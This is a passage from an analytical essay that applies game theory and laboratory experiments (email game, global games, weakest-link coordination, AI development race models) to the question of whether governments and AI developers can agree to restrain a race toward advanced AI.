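The experiments are strongest as evidence against two simple predictions, that rational players will always find the better equilibrium and that they will always choose the safer one. The first fails even when the players are students with a clear payoff table and a few dollars at stake, so it would be unwise to rely on it for governments. Cooperation was more common when the critical belief was lower, both in the pooled data and in the new experiment, whether students played one game or 16. This result is the most likely to carry over to states, though the percentages themselves probably won't.

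## How small doubts about a rival can undo cooperation

Unlike the students in the stag hunt experiments, two governments in an AI race have to estimate their payoffs, and their estimates will differ a little. Each government also has to guess what the other has concluded, and in some models a tiny error is enough to make both race, even if both are nearly certain that the race is an assurance game.

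The standard analysis of the assurance game assumes that the payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that every player knows them, every player knows that every player knows them, and so on without end.

### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that a long but finite chain of "I know that you know" can be very different from common knowledge. In his example, two players face one of two possible games, and only one player learns which game it is. The example is related to the coordinated attack problem, in which two generals can win only by attacking together and can communicate only through messengers who might be captured.

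The same logic applies to the running example, with T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0. Suppose an agreement is equally likely to be worth 3 to each side, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma, or 5.5, which makes it an assurance game. Only A learns which. If it is worth 5.5, A's computer automatically sends B a message, B's computer confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost, so on average 99 arrive. Each side then sees how many messages its own computer sent and chooses whether to cooperate or race.

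If R is 3, A races. If B receives no message, it is 99% sure that R is 3 and that A is racing, so B races too. Now suppose that R is 5.5 and A gets no confirmation of its message. Either the message or the confirmation was lost. A lost message is slightly more likely, because B could only send a confirmation if the message arrived. A therefore thinks there is a 50.25% chance that B received nothing and is racing. With R at 5.5, A would hold back only if it were 67% sure that B would too, so A races.

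B knows that A will race without a confirmation. If B confirmed A's message but heard nothing more, B thinks the confirmation probably never arrived, so B races too. The same reasoning applies after two, three or 99 messages. After 99 messages, both governments know that the agreement is worth 5.5, and each knows that the other knows it, and so on through dozens of layers, but they still race.

The argument works only if the critical belief, meaning how sure A must be of B's restraint before holding back itself, is high. At R = 10, A needs to be only 17% sure, and a missing confirmation still leaves it 49.75% sure, so A can hold back and the chain of doubt stops at the first step. The cutoff is almost exactly R = 6, where racing stops being risk-dominant.

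A real government is unlikely to refuse to cooperate after its 99th confirmation, and Rubinstein called the example paradoxical. But *Faulty Communication* finds that the result also holds when messages follow a more realistic timetable, and when groups of players meet publicly but never all at once. Who sends the messages matters more than their timing. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough. If an inspectorate sent the same report to both capitals, and each copy had a 1% chance of going missing, a government that received its copy would be 99% sure that the other had one too, far above the 67% it needs to cooperate.

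### Payoffs seen with a small error

The e-mail game is artificial, but the same unravelling occurs when both sides measure the payoffs imperfectly. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) introduced the global game, in which each player sees the payoffs with a small private error and must guess what the other saw.

Suppose R in the running example is unknown and equally likely to take any value in a wide range. Each side's analysts estimate R with an error of up to 0.1 in either direction, independent of the other side's error, and each government treats its own estimate as the true value.

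A government will race whatever its rival does if its estimate is below 5, because T is then larger than R. Suppose A's estimate is 5.01. A slightly prefers mutual restraint to racing while B holds back, but it would need to be 99% sure that B will hold back. B's estimate is as likely to be below A's as above it, and there is a 45% chance that it is below 5, in which case B races. A can therefore be at most 55% sure that B will hold back, so A races too.

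Even on the most hopeful assumption, that B restrains on every estimate of 5 or more, A does better to race if its own estimate is below 5.11. B can work this out, which makes racing B's better choice on any estimate below 5.20. A can work that out in turn. The table shows the estimate below which racing is the better choice after each round of this reasoning, for errors of up to 0.1 and up to 0.01.

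| Rounds of reasoning | Both race below (errors up to 0.1) | Both race below (errors up to 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.11 | 5.02 |
| 2 | 5.20 | 5.03 |
| 4 | 5.33 | 5.06 |
| 10 | 5.56 | 5.13 |
| 20 | 5.76 | 5.22 |
| No limit | 6 | 6 |

The process stops at R = 6. A government whose estimate of R is exactly at the point where both sides switch from racing to restraint thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be above or below that point. It therefore sees a 50% chance that its rival will show restraint, which is enough to make its own restraint worthwhile only when R is at least 6. When R is between 5 and 6, the game is an assurance game, but both sides race.

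With smaller errors, the reasoning takes more steps but reaches the same conclusion. If A's estimate is 5.5 and errors are at most 0.1, A is certain that R is above 5. But B might have seen 5.3, in which case it would have to allow for A having seen 5.1. And if A had seen 5.1, it would have to allow for B having seen 4.9 and racing for certain. Both sides know they are in an assurance game, but this is not common knowledge.

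Van Damme and Carlsson proved that this holds generally for two-player games with two choices each. As the errors shrink towards zero, the reasoning implies that both players must choose the risk-dominant action. This justifies risk dominance better than the claim that a player should treat an unknown rival's choice as a coin toss. The even odds here are about whose estimate is higher, which is consistent with assuming that the rival is reasoning too.

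Morris and Shin (2000) point out in their survey, *Global Games*, that players can reach the same choice without working through the rounds of reasoning. In a two-player game, a government can estimate R, assume its rival is equally likely to cooperate or not, and choose the better response. Morris and Shin extend this to large groups, where each player assumes that every possible proportion of cooperators among the others is equally likely.

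### What the argument leaves open above 6

The argument that rules out restraint below 6 starts from estimates of R under 5, where racing is best whatever the rival does. Ruling out racing above 6 would require a similar starting point, a possible state of the world in which restraint is best whatever the rival does. Without one, the argument doesn't show that both sides restrain whenever R is above 6. Morris and Shin assume both starting points.

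Raising R never makes holding back the best response to a rival that races, because the government then doesn't receive R. If both governments plan to race whatever their estimates, neither gains by changing its plan. Two equilibria therefore remain, one in which both hold back when their estimates exceed 6 and one in which they always race.

S must exceed P in at least some possible state. Suppose the side that holds back alone still gets a twentieth of the value of the agreement, perhaps through medicines it can buy from the winner. S is then R ÷ 20, which exceeds P when R is above 20. If both sides think such an R is possible, however unlikely, the reasoning can run downwards from there. A government that sees 19.9 thinks there is a one-in-eight chance that its rival saw more than 20. That is enough for it to hold back, because S is almost equal to P. The two chains of reasoning meet where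 R + S equals T + P, which is at R = 5.71. Governments race when they see an R below that and hold back when they see one above it. They therefore hold back when the true R is 8, even if neither expects it to reach 20.

Uncertainty about danger can have the same effect. In the loss-of-control model, if a disaster is nine times as bad as a win is good, racing is best whatever the rival does when the probability of losing control, q, is below 10%. If the loser also finishes its system, and the winner's AI can contain a runaway one only half the time, restraint is best whatever the rival does when q is above 22%. If both governments measure q with small private errors, reasoning inward from these two ranges leads to a single threshold of about 13%. Each side stops if its estimate is higher and races if it is lower. But if the loser's AI adds no danger, stopping alone is always worse than joining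 the race unless disaster is certain, so racing on every estimate remains an equilibrium.

### Rivals with private motives

In a global game, both sides are uncertain about the same thing, such as the value of an agreement or the difficulty of alignment. Governments are also uncertain about each other's motives. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) studies the case where nearly everyone is peaceful but each side suspects that the other might not be.

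Two countries each decide whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of building, c, but not its rival's. A country loses d if only its rival builds, and gains a small amount μ, minus c, if only it builds. If neither builds, both get zero, so R is 0, T is μ − c, P is −c and S is −d. Every possible cost is below d, so a country always does better to build if its rival builds. A country whose cost is below μ builds whatever its rival does. Any other country wants to build only if its rival will. In an AI race, c could include the leader's dislike of the danger or the spending, and it would be low for a leader who enjoyed the prestige of being first.

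If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, d is 12 and μ is 0.1, only 1% of countries have costs low enough to build whatever their rival does. A country with a cost of 0.2 therefore faces a 1% chance of losing 12 if it holds back. That risk, together with the small gain from getting ahead, is just enough to make it build. Now slightly more than 2% of countries build, which frightens countries with slightly higher costs.

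| Rounds of reasoning | Share of countries that build |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 3.6% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 30% |
| 15 | 80% |
| 17 | 100% |

In the end every country builds, even one with a cost of 10, which would gain the most if nobody did. A country with a cost of 9 would hold back if it saw just a 25% chance that its rival would too. Two such countries still build, although mutual restraint is both the better equilibrium and the risk-dominant one for them. Uncertainty about motives can therefore undo cooperation in cases where a small error about shared payoffs wouldn't.

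Whether the fear spreads to everyone depends on how the costs are distributed. Under Baliga and Sjöström's multiplier condition, it does for any positive μ if the share of countries with costs below c is at least c ÷ d for every c. In the example the share is c ÷ 10, so the condition holds. It fails if reluctant countries greatly outnumber eager ones. If the share with costs below c is instead (c ÷ 10)², and μ is 1, then 1% of countries still build regardless. But there is an equilibrium in which the fear stops spreading once 1.3% of countries build, because each one that joins makes little difference to the next. Everyone building is also an equilibrium, as it always is in this model.

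Small doubts alone don't satisfy the multiplier condition. If each government can place its rival's costs within a narrow range, with only a small chance that they fall outside it, mutual restraint survives. An arms race becomes inevitable only if the possible costs are widely spread and a few types are aggressive. Baliga and Sjöström also show that the contagion occurs only when both countries' costs are secret. If one country's costs are common knowledge, and it has few reasons to build, there is an equilibrium in which it and nearly every possible rival hold back. By this logic, a government with an unusually open political system could reassure its rival without learning much about that rival.

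### Why tough talk can help

Talks seem unlikely to solve this problem, because every type of country wants its rival to disarm. This is Aumann's objection to promises in an assurance game. Morris and Shin find that players in a global game also cannot achieve the best outcome by truthfully announcing what they have seen if each wants the other to cooperate regardless of its own plans. Baliga and Sjöström confirm that everyone still builds after the most obvious kind of talks, in which aggressive countries sound aggressive and peaceful ones sound peaceful.

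They find a subtler equilibrium that does work, in which each country announces that it is a dove or a hawk but is not bound by the announcement. With the same numbers (costs spread evenly up to 10, d at 12 and μ at 0.1), their equations give three groups.

| Type of country | Share | Announces | Builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough (cost below 1.53) | 15% | Dove | Always |
| Fairly tough (1.53 to 2.05) | 5% | Hawk | Only if the rival says dove |
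| Normal (above 2.05) | 80% | Dove | Only if the rival says hawk |

Very tough countries want to arm against an unarmed rival, so they pose as doves. Fairly tough countries care most about matching what their rival does, so they announce that they are hawks. This loses them the doves' trust, but it lets them know exactly what will happen next. When two countries both announce that they are hawks, each recognises that the other prefers mutual restraint, and neither arms.

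Removing the fairly tough countries from the group of doves stops the fear from spreading. They would have been the next to panic after the very tough, and their panic would have frightened the normal countries. Without them, a normal country that hears "dove" thinks there is a 16% chance the other country is lying, a risk it can accept.

Without talks, there is no chance that neither side builds. With talks, that chance is 64%, and there is a 12% chance that both build and a 24% chance that a very tough country arms alone against a normal one that trusted it. If only one country in a thousand would build regardless, the chance that neither builds rises to 85%, and it approaches 100% as such countries become rarer. But the model also has an equilibrium with talks in which the chance that neither side builds is only about half, and another in which both sides ignore the announcements.

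Baliga and Sjöström match the three types to historical cases. Winston Churchill proposed a pause in battleship building for 1913, the Germans responded as hawks, and a race followed. In 1935, Hitler signed an agreement to limit his fleet to 35% of Britain's but did not intend to honor it. Baliga and Sjöström read Ronald Reagan as a hawk who wanted a deal. He called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks. These labels are easier to assign afterwards than during a negotiation.

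They also warn that talks are useful only if few players would race whatever the rival did. A government that expects a decisive advantage from being first in AI, and isn't very worried about losing control, has a large μ. If many governments are like that, the race is close to a prisoner's dilemma, and announcements have no effect. A better agreement or stronger evidence of danger would have to reduce the number of such governments before talks could work.

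### Weapons that deter and weapons that frighten

In the models so far, players choose once, but in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008), two armed groups decide in every period whether to keep the peace or attack. Peace continues until one of them attacks, so R is the value of permanent peace. Chassang and Padro i Miquel call the gain from attacking a peaceful rival (T − R, or greed) the predatory motive for war, and the gain from attacking a rival that is also attacking (P − S, or fear) the preemptive motive.

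If everyone knows the value of peace exactly, peace can last whenever T is no greater than R, and fear plays no part. But if each group sees that value with a small private error, peace between equals can last only if R − T is greater than P − S. As in the running example, fear matters whenever there is doubt, however small. Attacking every time remains an equilibrium throughout, so meeting these conditions makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

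Weapons make war worse for both the attacker and the victim, which lowers T and S. The numbers below are one example.

| Weapons | T | R | P | S | R − T | P − S | Can peace last despite small doubts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 5.5 | 6 | 2 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Moderately destructive | 5 | 6 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | No |
| Extremely destructive | −10 | 6 | −20 | −21 | 16 | 1 | Yes |

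When neither side doubts the other, peace can last in every row, and each increase in weapons makes it safer. When each side has small doubts about the other, peace fails in the middle row, because the weapons hurt the victim of a surprise attack more than they deter the attacker. Chassang and Padro i Miquel use this to explain why nuclear weapons helped to prevent direct war between the superpowers, while semi-automatic rifles have fuelled civil wars in Africa. *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) also finds that raising the cost of conflict can make conflict more or less likely, depending on how high the cost already is.

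The nearest equivalent in an AI race is the threat to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence. The threat lowers T, which can only make R more likely to exceed T. But if sabotage works far better for the side that strikes first, the threat also lowers S, and two governments that read the situation slightly differently might be safer without it. Sabotage that each side could still carry out after being attacked would not have this drawback.

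When rivals doubt each other, inequality between them can help. Peace between unequal groups can last if both have R above T and the product of their R − T values exceeds the product of their P − S values. Two equal groups whose R − T is 1 and whose P − S is 1.5 fail this test, because the products are 1 and 2.25. Suppose one group then becomes stronger. It is more tempted to attack, so its R − T falls to 0.2, but it has little to fear, so its P − S falls to 0.1. Attacking is now nearly hopeless for the weaker group, so its R − T rises to 3, and striking first gains it little, so its P − S falls to 0.5. The products are now 0.6 and 0.05, and peace can last. If the weaker group becomes so weak that the stronger group's T rises above its R, peace fails again. A moderate lead in AI might therefore be more stable than a tie, though the model assumes that the weaker side cannot catch up later.

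Chassang and Padro i Miquel reach a similar conclusion about outside intervention. If everyone is sure of the payoffs, a promise that peacekeepers will arrive some time after the fighting starts makes war more likely, because a shorter war is less of a punishment. If they are unsure, the same promise can make war less likely, because a group that expects to be rescued has less reason to strike first. Similarly, the Brown students cooperated more when the payoff to a betrayed partner went up.

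### Shared evidence

The global game's single prediction depends on each side relying mainly on private information. If both sides also see the same public report, each can better judge what the other is thinking, and each side's doubts can stop adding to the other's. Baliga and Sjöström cite Christian Hellwig's finding that a precise enough public signal brings back several equilibria. They note that this finding does not carry over directly to their model, where the uncertainty is about each country's private motives and there is no shared fact to report.

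Morris and Shin calculate how precise the public report must be in an example where the assurance game covers a range of payoffs one unit wide, like the range from 5 to 6. If the typical private error is 0.1, a public report with a typical error of 0.17 or less allows several equilibria. If the private error is 0.01, a public error of 0.05 is small enough. In the second case, the report can be five times less accurate than each side's own intelligence because its value is that each side knows the other has read it.

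This is a practical argument for joint assessments of AI danger. Two governments that each had excellent secret evidence might still race, while a rougher assessment published to both could make restraint possible. Racing would remain an equilibrium, however, and where a global game would have led both sides to restrain, public information can make racing possible again. Morris and Shin find that public news moves players further than its content alone would justify, because each knows that the others are reacting to it. A gloomy public report about the prospects for an agreement could therefore do more harm than the same news delivered privately.

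Another objection is that people don't reason through dozens of steps. With errors of up to 0.01, four rounds of reasoning rule out restraint only up to R = 5.06, so two governments that stopped there would have no proof that cooperation must fail at 5.5. The smaller the errors, the more rounds it takes to rule out restraint at 5.5. Morris and Shin's shortcut avoids this problem for a government that responds to uncertainty by assuming even odds, because it reaches R = 6 in one step. Experiments could test whether people do this.

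### What players do with public and private information

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2001), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, tested the theory on 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona, in 25 sessions of 15, using a game from a model of traders attacking a currency. Each student chose between a safe option, which paid 20 points in half of the rounds and 50 in the other half, and a risky one, which paid Y points if enough others also chose it and nothing otherwise. The risky option corresponds to restraint in an AI race. Y varied at random from 10 to 90, and the higher it was, the fewer students had to choose the risky option for it to pay. In 13 sessions every student saw Y. In the other 12, each student saw only a private estimate of Y, which could be off by up to 10 points.

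In most sessions, the safe payoff was 20 and the game had two equilibria when Y was between 20 and 76. The best outcome would have been for everyone to take the risk whenever Y was above 20. Under the global-game argument, 15 players with tiny errors would switch to the risky choice only at 44. When the safe payoff was 50, the best threshold was 50 and the global-game switching point was 64.

When everybody saw Y, the students quickly settled on a common switching point. In every such session, this point lay between the best possible one and the one the global-game argument selects, so the students cooperated in cases where that argument predicts they would not. They also earned more than the students with private figures. *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) reports that behaviour was only slightly closer to the global-game prediction with private information.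 A higher safe payoff raised the switching point, as the theory predicts. Public information did not make outcomes less predictable, as one would expect it to if several equilibria were really in play.

The students seem to have reasoned more simply than the full chain requires. With public information, their choices were consistent with each student expecting every other student to take the risk with some fixed probability, and responding to that expectation. This is close to Morris and Shin's shortcut, but with a probability somewhat above one half.

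An earlier experiment by Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter was less encouraging. Heinemann and colleagues report that it also found no significant difference between public and private information, but that subjects settled on the safe equilibrium in both. Both experiments differ from an AI race in one way that favours cooperation. When Y was above 76, the risky option paid off even for a student who chose it alone, so cooperation was the best choice whatever the others did. A government that would lose everything by stopping alone is never in that position.

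## Races with many players

Most of the models described so far have two players, but several companies are racing to develop advanced AI, under at least two rival governments. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams make a disaster more likely. In an assurance game, if one racer is enough to ruin the benefits of restraint for everyone, each player also needs more trust in the others as the number of players grows.

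### When one racer is enough

Suppose n players each choose once whether to race or hold back. If all hold back, each gets R. If anyone races, every player that held back gets S. A racer gets T if all the others hold back and P if anyone else races too. This is a weakest-link game, in which everyone's result depends on the least cooperative player.

What matters to each player is whether all its rivals restrain, so the critical belief p* now applies to the chance that all of them do. If each of the n − 1 rivals restrains with probability p, independently of the others, that chance is p multiplied by itself n − 1 times. Restraint therefore pays only when

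p^(n − 1) ≥ p*.

With T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, the table shows how likely each rival's restraint must be.

| Players | R = 6 (p* = 50%) | R = 10 (p* = 17%) | R = 50 (p* = 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 17% | 2% |
| 3 | 71% | 41% | 15% |
| 5 | 84% | 64% | 38% |
| 10 | 93% | 82% | 65% |
| 20 | 96% | 91% | 82% |

A better agreement can make up for extra players, but the required payoff, R, rises very fast. If each rival is 50% likely to restrain, R must be at least 6 with two players, 20 with five and 516 with ten. When rivals differ, the chance that all of them restrain can't be higher than the chance that the least trusted one does.

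Assuming that rivals choose independently can make it look much less likely that they will all restrain. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a law will make all nine rivals restrain, and that without it each restrains with probability 30%. Each rival is then 72% likely to restrain. If their choices were independent, the chance that all nine restrained would be 5%, but because the law affects them all, it is 60%. Morris and Shin's rule for large groups, under which every possible number of cooperators is equally likely, also allows choices to be correlated. With n players, the chance that everyone else restrains is then 1 in n, so the R needed is 6 with two players, 9 with five and 14 with ten.

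In other groups, a few racers do no harm. If there are ten developers but only three can build a dangerous system, the other seven can race without undermining the agreement. At R = 10, each of the three has to be 41% sure that each of the other two will hold back, instead of 82% sure of each of nine rivals. This is a threshold game, in which restraint works as long as enough of the important players take part.

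If an agreement can survive any one player racing, every player would like to be the one that races, because it would get the lead as well as the benefits of everyone else's restraint. T could then rise above R, and the players would be close to a game of Chicken.

### Which kind of group AI developers are

Among the leading developers, a halt to the most dangerous work looks like a weakest-link game. If the first developer to build superintelligence takes the whole prize, a single developer that carries on takes it from all those that stopped. A single careless developer is also enough to cause a disaster if any runaway AI can cause one.

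Few developers are at the frontier. On the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place with 53 points in early September 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 at the end of the month. Google, Meta and xAI are competing with them. At R = 10, an agreement among these five companies would require each to be 64% sure that each of the others would comply. If the United States and China could each answer for their own companies, there would be two players, and each would need to be only 17% sure of the other. National regulation helps an international agreement partly by reducing the number of players.

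Open-weight models complicate this because anyone can run or modify their published parameters. SiliconANGLE reported in September 2026 that Xiaomi said its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the same index, against 45 for GLM-5.3 and 44 for Kimi K3. All three models come from Chinese companies that are behind the leaders, so for now these companies resemble the minor players of a threshold game.

The followers would not stay minor players if the leaders stopped. Suppose they are a year behind and keep up their pace. They would catch up in one year if the leaders halted, and in two if the leaders continued at half speed. The followers might slow down as well, since they learn from the leaders' products and published research. But unless they join the agreement or someone limits their computing power, restraint among the leaders alone lasts only about as long as their lead. A follower that joins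 late also can't recall the models it has already released.

### Weakest-link experiments

The classic laboratory test is *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). Each student in a group chose a whole number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. A student earned $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest number chosen in the group, minus $0.10 times the student's own number. If everybody chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if everybody chose 1, each earned $0.70. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Any number is an equilibrium if the whole group chooses it, and everyone earns more when that number is higher.

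If the others choose only 7 or 1, a student does better with 7 when there is at least a 50% chance that nobody chooses 1. With one partner, the student must be 50% sure that the partner will choose 7, but in a group of 15, the student must be 95% sure of this for each of the other 14.

Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, reports that groups of 14 to 16 students failed to sustain cooperation. Their choices varied widely at first but fell quickly, and 72% of the students were choosing 1 within ten rounds. The experimenters then removed the cost of choosing a high number, so nobody could lose by trusting the group. Immediately, 84% chose 7, and 96% did by the fifth round. This cooperation did not last when the cost returned, and 84% were choosing 1 within five rounds.

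Pairs did far better. When the same two students played together repeatedly, 12 of 14 pairs reached the best outcome. Students who changed partners every round did not, so some of the success came from having the same partner. The table shows the lowest number chosen in the fifth round, using figures from several experiments collected in Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006).

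| Group size | Groups | Everyone chose 7 | Someone chose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

The biggest drop is between two players and three, which is worrying for an agreement that begins with two governments and must then admit a third.

Some of the groups of three and all of the groups of six come from Knez and Camerer (1994), *Creating Expectational Assets in the Laboratory*. They found that merging two groups into a larger one always hurt cooperation. They call a group's shared belief about its weakest member an "expectational asset", or a liability if the belief is pessimistic. Two alliances that had each learned to hold back could lose that asset by combining, because neither would know what to expect of the other.

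### How large groups kept cooperating

Weber tested whether a large group can cooperate if it starts small. He used the same game with every payoff $0.40 lower. In all five sessions where 12 students played together from the start, the lowest choice fell to 1. In the other 12 sessions, two students started as a pair and the rest joined in later rounds, almost always one at a time, on a schedule everyone knew.

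In nine of these sessions, the newcomers had seen the lowest choice in every earlier round, and everyone knew that they had. In the other three, the newcomers waited in another room and knew nothing about the group's earlier choices. The table shows each session's lowest choice in the fourth round with all 12 players.

| How the group formed | Sessions | Lowest choices |
|---|---|---|
| 12 players from the start | 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 |
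| Grew, and newcomers saw the record | 9 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 |
| Grew, and newcomers did not see it | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |

Three of the nine groups whose newcomers saw the record kept a lowest choice of 7 as they grew to 12 players, which no group of that size had done before. Four of the nine still fell to 1. With so few sessions, the difference from the groups that started large is only weakly significant. Newcomers usually caused the falls in the lowest choice, since 24 of the 34 happened in a round when the group grew. One group apparently came to expect the lowest choice to fall by 1 whenever somebody joined, and its members lowered their choices in advance.

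The record mattered because each player could infer from it what the others expected. A newcomer who had seen six rounds of 7 could reasonably choose 7, and the existing members could expect this because they knew what the newcomer had seen. Without the record, newcomers and existing members had to guess what the others would choose. The speed of growth probably mattered too. In a later experiment, Weber let student managers decide when to add members to their groups. All four added members too fast at first, and cooperation fell. Two of them started again more slowly and reached groups of 12 whose lowest choices were 6 and 7.

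In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017), players could leave a group or merge with another, and larger groups could earn more. In most of the experimental communities, large, fully cooperative groups grew out of small "seed" groups whose members made the highest effort and did not panic when someone's effort slipped. This contrasts with Knez and Camerer's finding that mergers always hurt, but players in the 2017 experiment chose whom to join and could leave, whereas players had no choice under Weber's schedule or in Knez and Camerer's mergers.

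*When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006) reviewed this literature and concluded that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in and outside the laboratory. Devetag and Ortmann argue that the early experiments removed most of what helps people cooperate. Groups do better when they can talk, see what each member chose, play many rounds at low stakes, or lose little when someone doesn't cooperate. In one experiment, students played 75 slightly different stag hunts with members of the same group of eight. In the last ten rounds, about 90% of their choices were cooperative, even in games where racing was risk-dominant.

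Devetag and Ortmann's conclusion gives some hope for AI, because governments can talk and can observe some of what their rivals do. But van Huyck and colleagues' large groups did best when players lost nothing by trusting the others, and that is the condition an AI race is furthest from meeting. Devetag and Ortmann also concede that researchers had hardly checked how well the laboratory games match real ones.

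### A race among many teams

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which teams copy whatever is working for others, much as the players in Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model do. The teams need no beliefs about each other.

Teams need W steps of development to reach "AI supremacy" in some field, and the first to finish wins a prize B. Each step also brings a smaller benefit b, which teams share in proportion to their speed. A safe team pays a cost c at every step and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed s, but with probability p_r a disaster wipes out everything it has earned. It may also be caught at any step, in which case it loses that step's benefit. Teams can be always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means they start safe and stay safe only while all the other teams do.

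The results depend on how close the prize is. In the early regime, W is small and the prize far outweighs the benefits along the way. If all N teams are safe, each gets 1/N of the prize. If any team is unsafe, the safe teams get nothing, and the unsafe ones split the prize, which they reach s times sooner and keep with probability 1 − p_r. If k teams are unsafe, each therefore gets s(1 − p_r)/k.

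To find which strategy imitation favors, Han and colleagues give equal weight to every possible mixture of safe and unsafe teams, as Morris and Shin's rule does. A safe team earns something in only one of the N mixtures. An unsafe team earns something in all of them, in amounts proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/N. Safety wins when

p_r > 1 − 1 ÷ (N × H × s),

where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. The table takes s = 1.5, so unsafe teams are 50% faster. Its middle column of thresholds follows from the same payoffs, by comparing a lone racer's s(1 − p_r) with the safe team's 1/N.

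| Teams | All safe is better than all unsafe above | All safe is an equilibrium above | Imitation favors safety above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| 3 | 33% | 78% | 88% |
| 5 | 33% | 87% | 94% |
| 10 | 33% | 93% | 98% |

Adding teams greatly raises the level of danger needed to make them behave safely, but it doesn't change the level at which everyone would be better off if all teams were safe. With five teams, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the danger is between 33% and 87%. Between 87% and 94%, it is an assurance game in which the teams still end up unsafe. Han and colleagues think regulation is needed from 33% to 94%, but that below 33% it would do harm by slowing useful innovation.

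The thresholds are so high because an unsafe team loses only its own winnings in a disaster. Han and colleagues also try a version in which the other teams lose their earnings too, but this changes nothing in the early regime, because safe teams that have lost the race have little left to lose. In the loss-of-control model, where a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint became an equilibrium at 10%. So how the thresholds rise with the number of teams is more informative than their level.

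In the late regime, the prize is so distant that the benefits of each step matter more than the prize, and conditional teams do well. An unsafe team that meets them gains an advantage for one step, after which its rivals become unsafe too. If nobody ever detects unsafe work, conditional teams beat unsafe ones whenever p_r exceeds c ÷ b, however many teams there are. With b = 6 and c = 1, the threshold is about 17%.

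But teams do better when all are safe than when all are unsafe only if p_r exceeds N × c ÷ b, because each team pays for its own precautions while they all share a fixed market. This threshold is 33% for two teams and 83% for five. Han and colleagues conclude that teams in the late regime can be too cautious, and that regulators should then encourage risk-taking.

This conclusion depends on a doubtful detail of the payoff formulas, in which a conditional team that turns unsafe in retaliation runs no risk of disaster. If it ran the same risk as the others, it would beat unsafe teams only above N × c ÷ b, the point at which safety becomes better for everyone, and this reason for encouraging risk would disappear. The two-team version gives the same result when a disaster costs every team in the race all its earnings. The model also leaves out harm to anyone outside the race.

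The decisive lead Aschenbrenner describes belongs to the early regime, where retaliation comes too late to matter. A long competition between companies selling AI products is closer to the late regime. The same company could be in both, selling products every month while hoping to build superintelligence first.

In Han and colleagues' population, every team is equally likely to race any other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, instead put the teams on networks, where each races only against its neighbours. When all teams had the same number of neighbours, little changed. When a few teams had many connections and most had few, unsafe behaviour became much rarer under almost all conditions, in both regimes. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry by concentrating on a minority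 of participants. This approach works best where firms compete in many separate markets. It works less well if everyone is competing for the same superintelligence, because a poorly connected team can still win.

### Pledges that bind only together

In a weakest-link game, a player who restrains alone gets S. A conditional pledge removes that risk. Each player promises to restrain, but the promises bind only if everyone makes them.

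In a game with ten players and R = 6, if each rival is 80% likely to cooperate, the chance that all nine do is 13%. Unconditional restraint then has an average payoff of 0.81, and racing against rivals who set no conditions averages 1.54. A conditional pledge averages 1.67, because the player who makes it gets 6 if everyone joins and 1 if anyone refuses. Refusing to pledge yields 1, because the refusal releases everyone else from their pledges.

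If a pledge binds only when everyone signs, a player whose rivals refuse can still race and get P, as it would have without pledging. It therefore loses nothing by signing, whatever it expects the others to do, and the critical belief for signing falls to zero. This works even in a prisoner's dilemma, because it requires only that R is greater than P. Bova and colleagues' windfall clause works the same way, taking effect only when every competitor has signed.

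But once everyone has signed, a player that keeps its pledge still gets S if another cheats in secret. The condition protects a player only while it decides whether to join, so inspections have to protect it afterwards. Until the last player signs, all the players go on racing, which the pledge allows.

Unanimity also gives every player a veto, which it can use to demand concessions. Treaties often require only a set number of ratifications to come into force. If ten countries are each 90% likely to ratify, independently of each other, there is a 35% chance that all ten do, a 74% chance that at least nine do, and a 93% chance that at least eight do. But a lower threshold brings back the temptation to stay outside, and the treaty may come into force without the country whose restraint matters most.

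### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, sets a high bar for entry into force. All 44 states named in the treaty must ratify it first. These states had taken part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors, so the list included every country the negotiators thought might soon test a bomb.

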